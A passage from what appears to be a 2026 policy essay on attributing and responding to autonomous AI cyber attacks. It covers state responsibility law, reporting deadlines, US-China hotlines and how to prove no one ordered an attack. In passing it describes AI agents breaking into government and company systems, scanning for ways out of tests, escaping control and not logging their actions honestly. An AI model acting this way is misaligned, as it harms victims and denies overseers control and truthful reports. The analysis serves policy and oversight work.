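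If a private company was running the agent, the United States would normally not be responsible for the attack. Article 8 makes a state responsible for what private actors do only if it instructed, directed or controlled them. The International Court of Justice set a demanding standard for control in its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, which held that financing, equipping and organising a rebel force, and even selecting its targets, was not enough. Many governments also accept a duty not to knowingly let people use their territory to harm other states, but they disagree about whether that duty is binding in cyberspace. Even if it is binding, a government that had not heard of the attack would not have breached it.

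China would take a legal risk by responding quickly. A state may sometimes answer an unlawful act with countermeasures, which would otherwise be unlawful, but only against the state responsible. If it targets the wrong state, its countermeasure is unlawful even if the mistake was honest. When the origin of an attack is unclear, the responding state may instead be able to plead necessity, according to the Korean case study. It has to show that it faced a grave and imminent danger and had no other way to protect an essential interest. The plea fits an undirected AI attack quite well, because it could justify disabling a foreign server without accusing the country that hosts it.

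*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a treaty that explicitly covers autonomous systems and makes a state responsible for what its system does "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation". The state could escape responsibility by proving both that it had kept enough human control over the system and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. None of the systems scored in the paper would reach the required level of control for wholly civilian targets.

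However, the wording may have a loophole. The basic rule covers only actions within the authorisation, so if an agent attacked something it was never authorised to touch, its state could argue that the rule does not apply. The state would then not have to prove anything about human control. The existing rule in Article 7 is stricter on this point.

### Whose system, who deployed it, who commanded it

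Much of the confusion arises because "who did it?" combines several questions. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, October 2026), by several of the same researchers, separates three of them, and answering one does not settle the others. Technical attribution establishes which state's system acted. Operational attribution identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated it. Command attribution establishes whether the commander who authorised the operation knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful ones.

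Malik and colleagues consider the technical attribution of NotPetya resolved, citing evidence in the 2020 US indictment. The malware reused a password-stealing routine called Mimikatz and code from earlier wipers by the Russian group held responsible. The attackers' infrastructure also overlapped with that of a 2016 intrusion into the World Anti-Doping Agency. Mimikatz is weak evidence of Russian involvement because anyone can download it. The reused wiper code and overlapping infrastructure are harder to explain if someone else was responsible.

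Malik and colleagues classify the operational level as undocumented because no public record shows who authorised the deployment. This test is very strict, since usually only the accused government has a document showing that. The indictment names a GRU unit and describes what individual officers did, which many people would accept as an answer to "who deployed it?"

Responsibility at the command level is also undocumented. NotPetya did extensive damage outside Ukraine, and the public does not know whether a commander approved the damage, foresaw it or was surprised by it. Separating the levels of responsibility makes it possible to say that Russia's military attacked Ukraine with NotPetya without also claiming that it meant to cripple a Danish shipping company.

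The framework is harder to apply to an undirected AI attack, because it assumes that a state fielded the system. If a military laboratory's agent escaped from a test, the operational record would show only that someone had started a test. Liability would then depend on what the commanders should have known. Malik and colleagues point out that an international tribunal, in the *Blaškić* case, refused to hold a commander liable merely for knowing of some risk, and required information that put him on notice of offences. The statute of the International Criminal Court is somewhat broader, but earlier warnings would still matter a great deal. A commander whose staff had seen agents scanning for ways out two weeks before the attack, as OpenAI's staff did, would be in a much weaker position than one who had no such warning.

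### When the reporting clock starts

Several new laws require AI developers to report serious incidents quickly. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, specifies how many days this means.

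The last column of the table applies each deadline to the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, as if the rule had covered it. OpenAI discovered that break-in 44 to 74 days after it happened and told the Australian government on day 84.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Last permitted report of the Medicare break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | Day 59 to 89 |
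| New York, as passed in 2025 | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one | Day 47 to 77 |
| EU code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | Day 49 to 79 |

Even the fastest of these rules would not have shortened the first 44 to 74 days of the delay, because the deadlines start only once the developer knows something about the incident. New York's deadline would have shortened the delay by 7 to 37 days, and California's might not have shortened it at all.

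Small differences in how a law defines the start of a reporting deadline could matter as much as the number of days allowed. OpenAI said it had been checking the facts between discovering the break-in and reporting it. If a deadline ran from when a developer reasonably believed an incident had occurred, it would probably have been running for most of that time. When New York's governor announced the final version of the RAISE Act, she described the deadline as 72 hours from "determining" that an incident had occurred, which a developer could read as permission to finish its investigation before the 72 hours begin.

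The European wording would not have helped in the Hugging Face case either. OpenAI told the public within a day of learning that its own models were involved, so none of the deadlines would have made it act sooner.

California's law probably did not require most of the 2026 attacks to be reported. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Reports go to a state office, so the law would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

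A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can discourage developers from looking for incidents. The EU code partly addresses this by asking signatories to search for them, for instance in news reports and research papers. A stronger rule would require developers to search their own logs on a schedule. If Anthropic had searched its test records every 30 days, it could have found its April break-in within about a month, instead of after 12 to 16 weeks. This assumes the search would have detected the break-in, but Anthropic's first search missed an incident.

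Malik and colleagues propose a deadline that starts before any harm occurs. A government would have to notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for offensive cyber operations that could affect civilian infrastructure. This would create a record of what it had authorised before anyone had a reason to rewrite it. But they examined oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one, the US congressional intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today. They overlook a US law that already requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees in writing after a sensitive military cyber operation, although its 48-hour deadline runs from the operation rather than its authorisation.

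### Lines between governments

The best-known cyber hotline connects Washington and Moscow. The two governments set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers under a 1987 agreement to exchange messages about arms control at any hour. In 2013 they agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too, and added a telephone line between a White House official and a senior member of Russia's Security Council.

American officials used the centres on 31 October 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the presidential election. They had publicly blamed Russia 24 days earlier, and Russia kept denying it. Because the message was a warning to a suspect, it is weak evidence of how well the centres would work if one side needed to ask whether an attack was an accident. Al-Sayed (2026) writes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that people often suggest the centres as a model for a US-Chinese AI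 channel, and thinks the model could work if the new channel avoids the centres' limitations.

The United States and China announced such a channel in September 2026. The White House called it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese version used "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that negotiators had earlier discussed having each side tell the other when an autonomous system did something that might look like an attack.

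The channel does not seem to have opened yet. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it (covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when they would apply. Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

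Neither government's September announcement defined "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the word would cover a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer the line on each side. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when an incident was serious enough to raise with each other.

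Triolo's first condition seems the more important one. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a Chinese government portal in June instead of an Australian one, Beijing might have called Washington that week. American officials would have made inquiries, found nothing, and truthfully said they knew of no American involvement. When OpenAI found the break-in in August, that answer would have looked like a lie. It would be better for officials to say "we don't know yet" and ask the companies to search their logs.

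Contact in a crisis also depends on both governments being willing to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an AI emergency. There are signs of such a habit between their armed forces. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers held their annual safety talks in Shanghai later that month, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

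### Proving that nobody gave the order

The balloon is also an example of one government not believing another's claim of an accident. China said it was a civilian weather airship that the wind had blown off course. American officials later came to think that the wind probably had pushed it off its planned route, but they never accepted that it was a weather airship. China's explanation was apparently partly true and partly a cover story, and the Americans had about a week to decide how much of it to believe.

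An AI accident could be even harder to judge. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or come under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might struggle to tell any of these from an attack that was ordered. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

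Suppose an American company's AI agent has damaged a Chinese power company's network, and Washington wants to show that nobody ordered it. Washington could start by handing over the agent's instructions and a transcript of everything the agent did. Chinese investigators could compare the commands and times in the transcript with the power company's own logs. If the two records matched in detail, the investigators could be fairly sure that they had the right agent. They still couldn't rule out an order given elsewhere or left out of the transcript.

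They would also worry that the Americans had edited the files. The company could reduce this worry by sending an outside body a digital fingerprint of its logs every night, a short code that changes if anyone alters the logs. If the logs from the night of the attack still matched their fingerprint, nobody had altered them since it was sent. The fingerprint would not show that the logs were complete or that the agent had recorded its actions honestly, which some of OpenAI's agents had failed to do.

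Evidence is more convincing when it would be hard to stage. OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's own network as well as Hugging Face, which makes it less likely that someone ordered the attack. The company could also let Chinese experts restart the model from the same point and see whether it attacked again without being told to. Anthropic ran a similar test in its own investigation. But letting Chinese experts do this would give a rival access to a powerful model, and perhaps to software flaws that the United States wanted to keep secret.

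A chapter in the collection by Levite and colleagues proposes a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model for handling cyber incidents. The two countries' ships and aircraft had been dangerously harassing each other at sea. Under the agreement, officials met every year and could raise complaints in private, which made it easier to tell whether an incident was due to a reckless captain or a deliberate policy, and reduced the pressure to respond in public. The chapter acknowledges that the method requires a good deal of trust, because states often withhold evidence that would reveal secret capabilities. It also worked between navies whose ships could usually see each other, whereas a government may not know that an AI agent from one of its companies is involved in an incident.

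Even with OpenAI's cooperation, METR and Redwood's investigators spent six days examining one week of activity. If an agent interfered with a nuclear command network, officials might have only minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked. Any transcript would arrive too late, so the other government could help most by having the agent switched off. The victim could see the attack stop and would then have more time to examine the evidence. The shutdown wouldn't prove that the attack was an accident, since a guilty government could call off its own agent just as easily.
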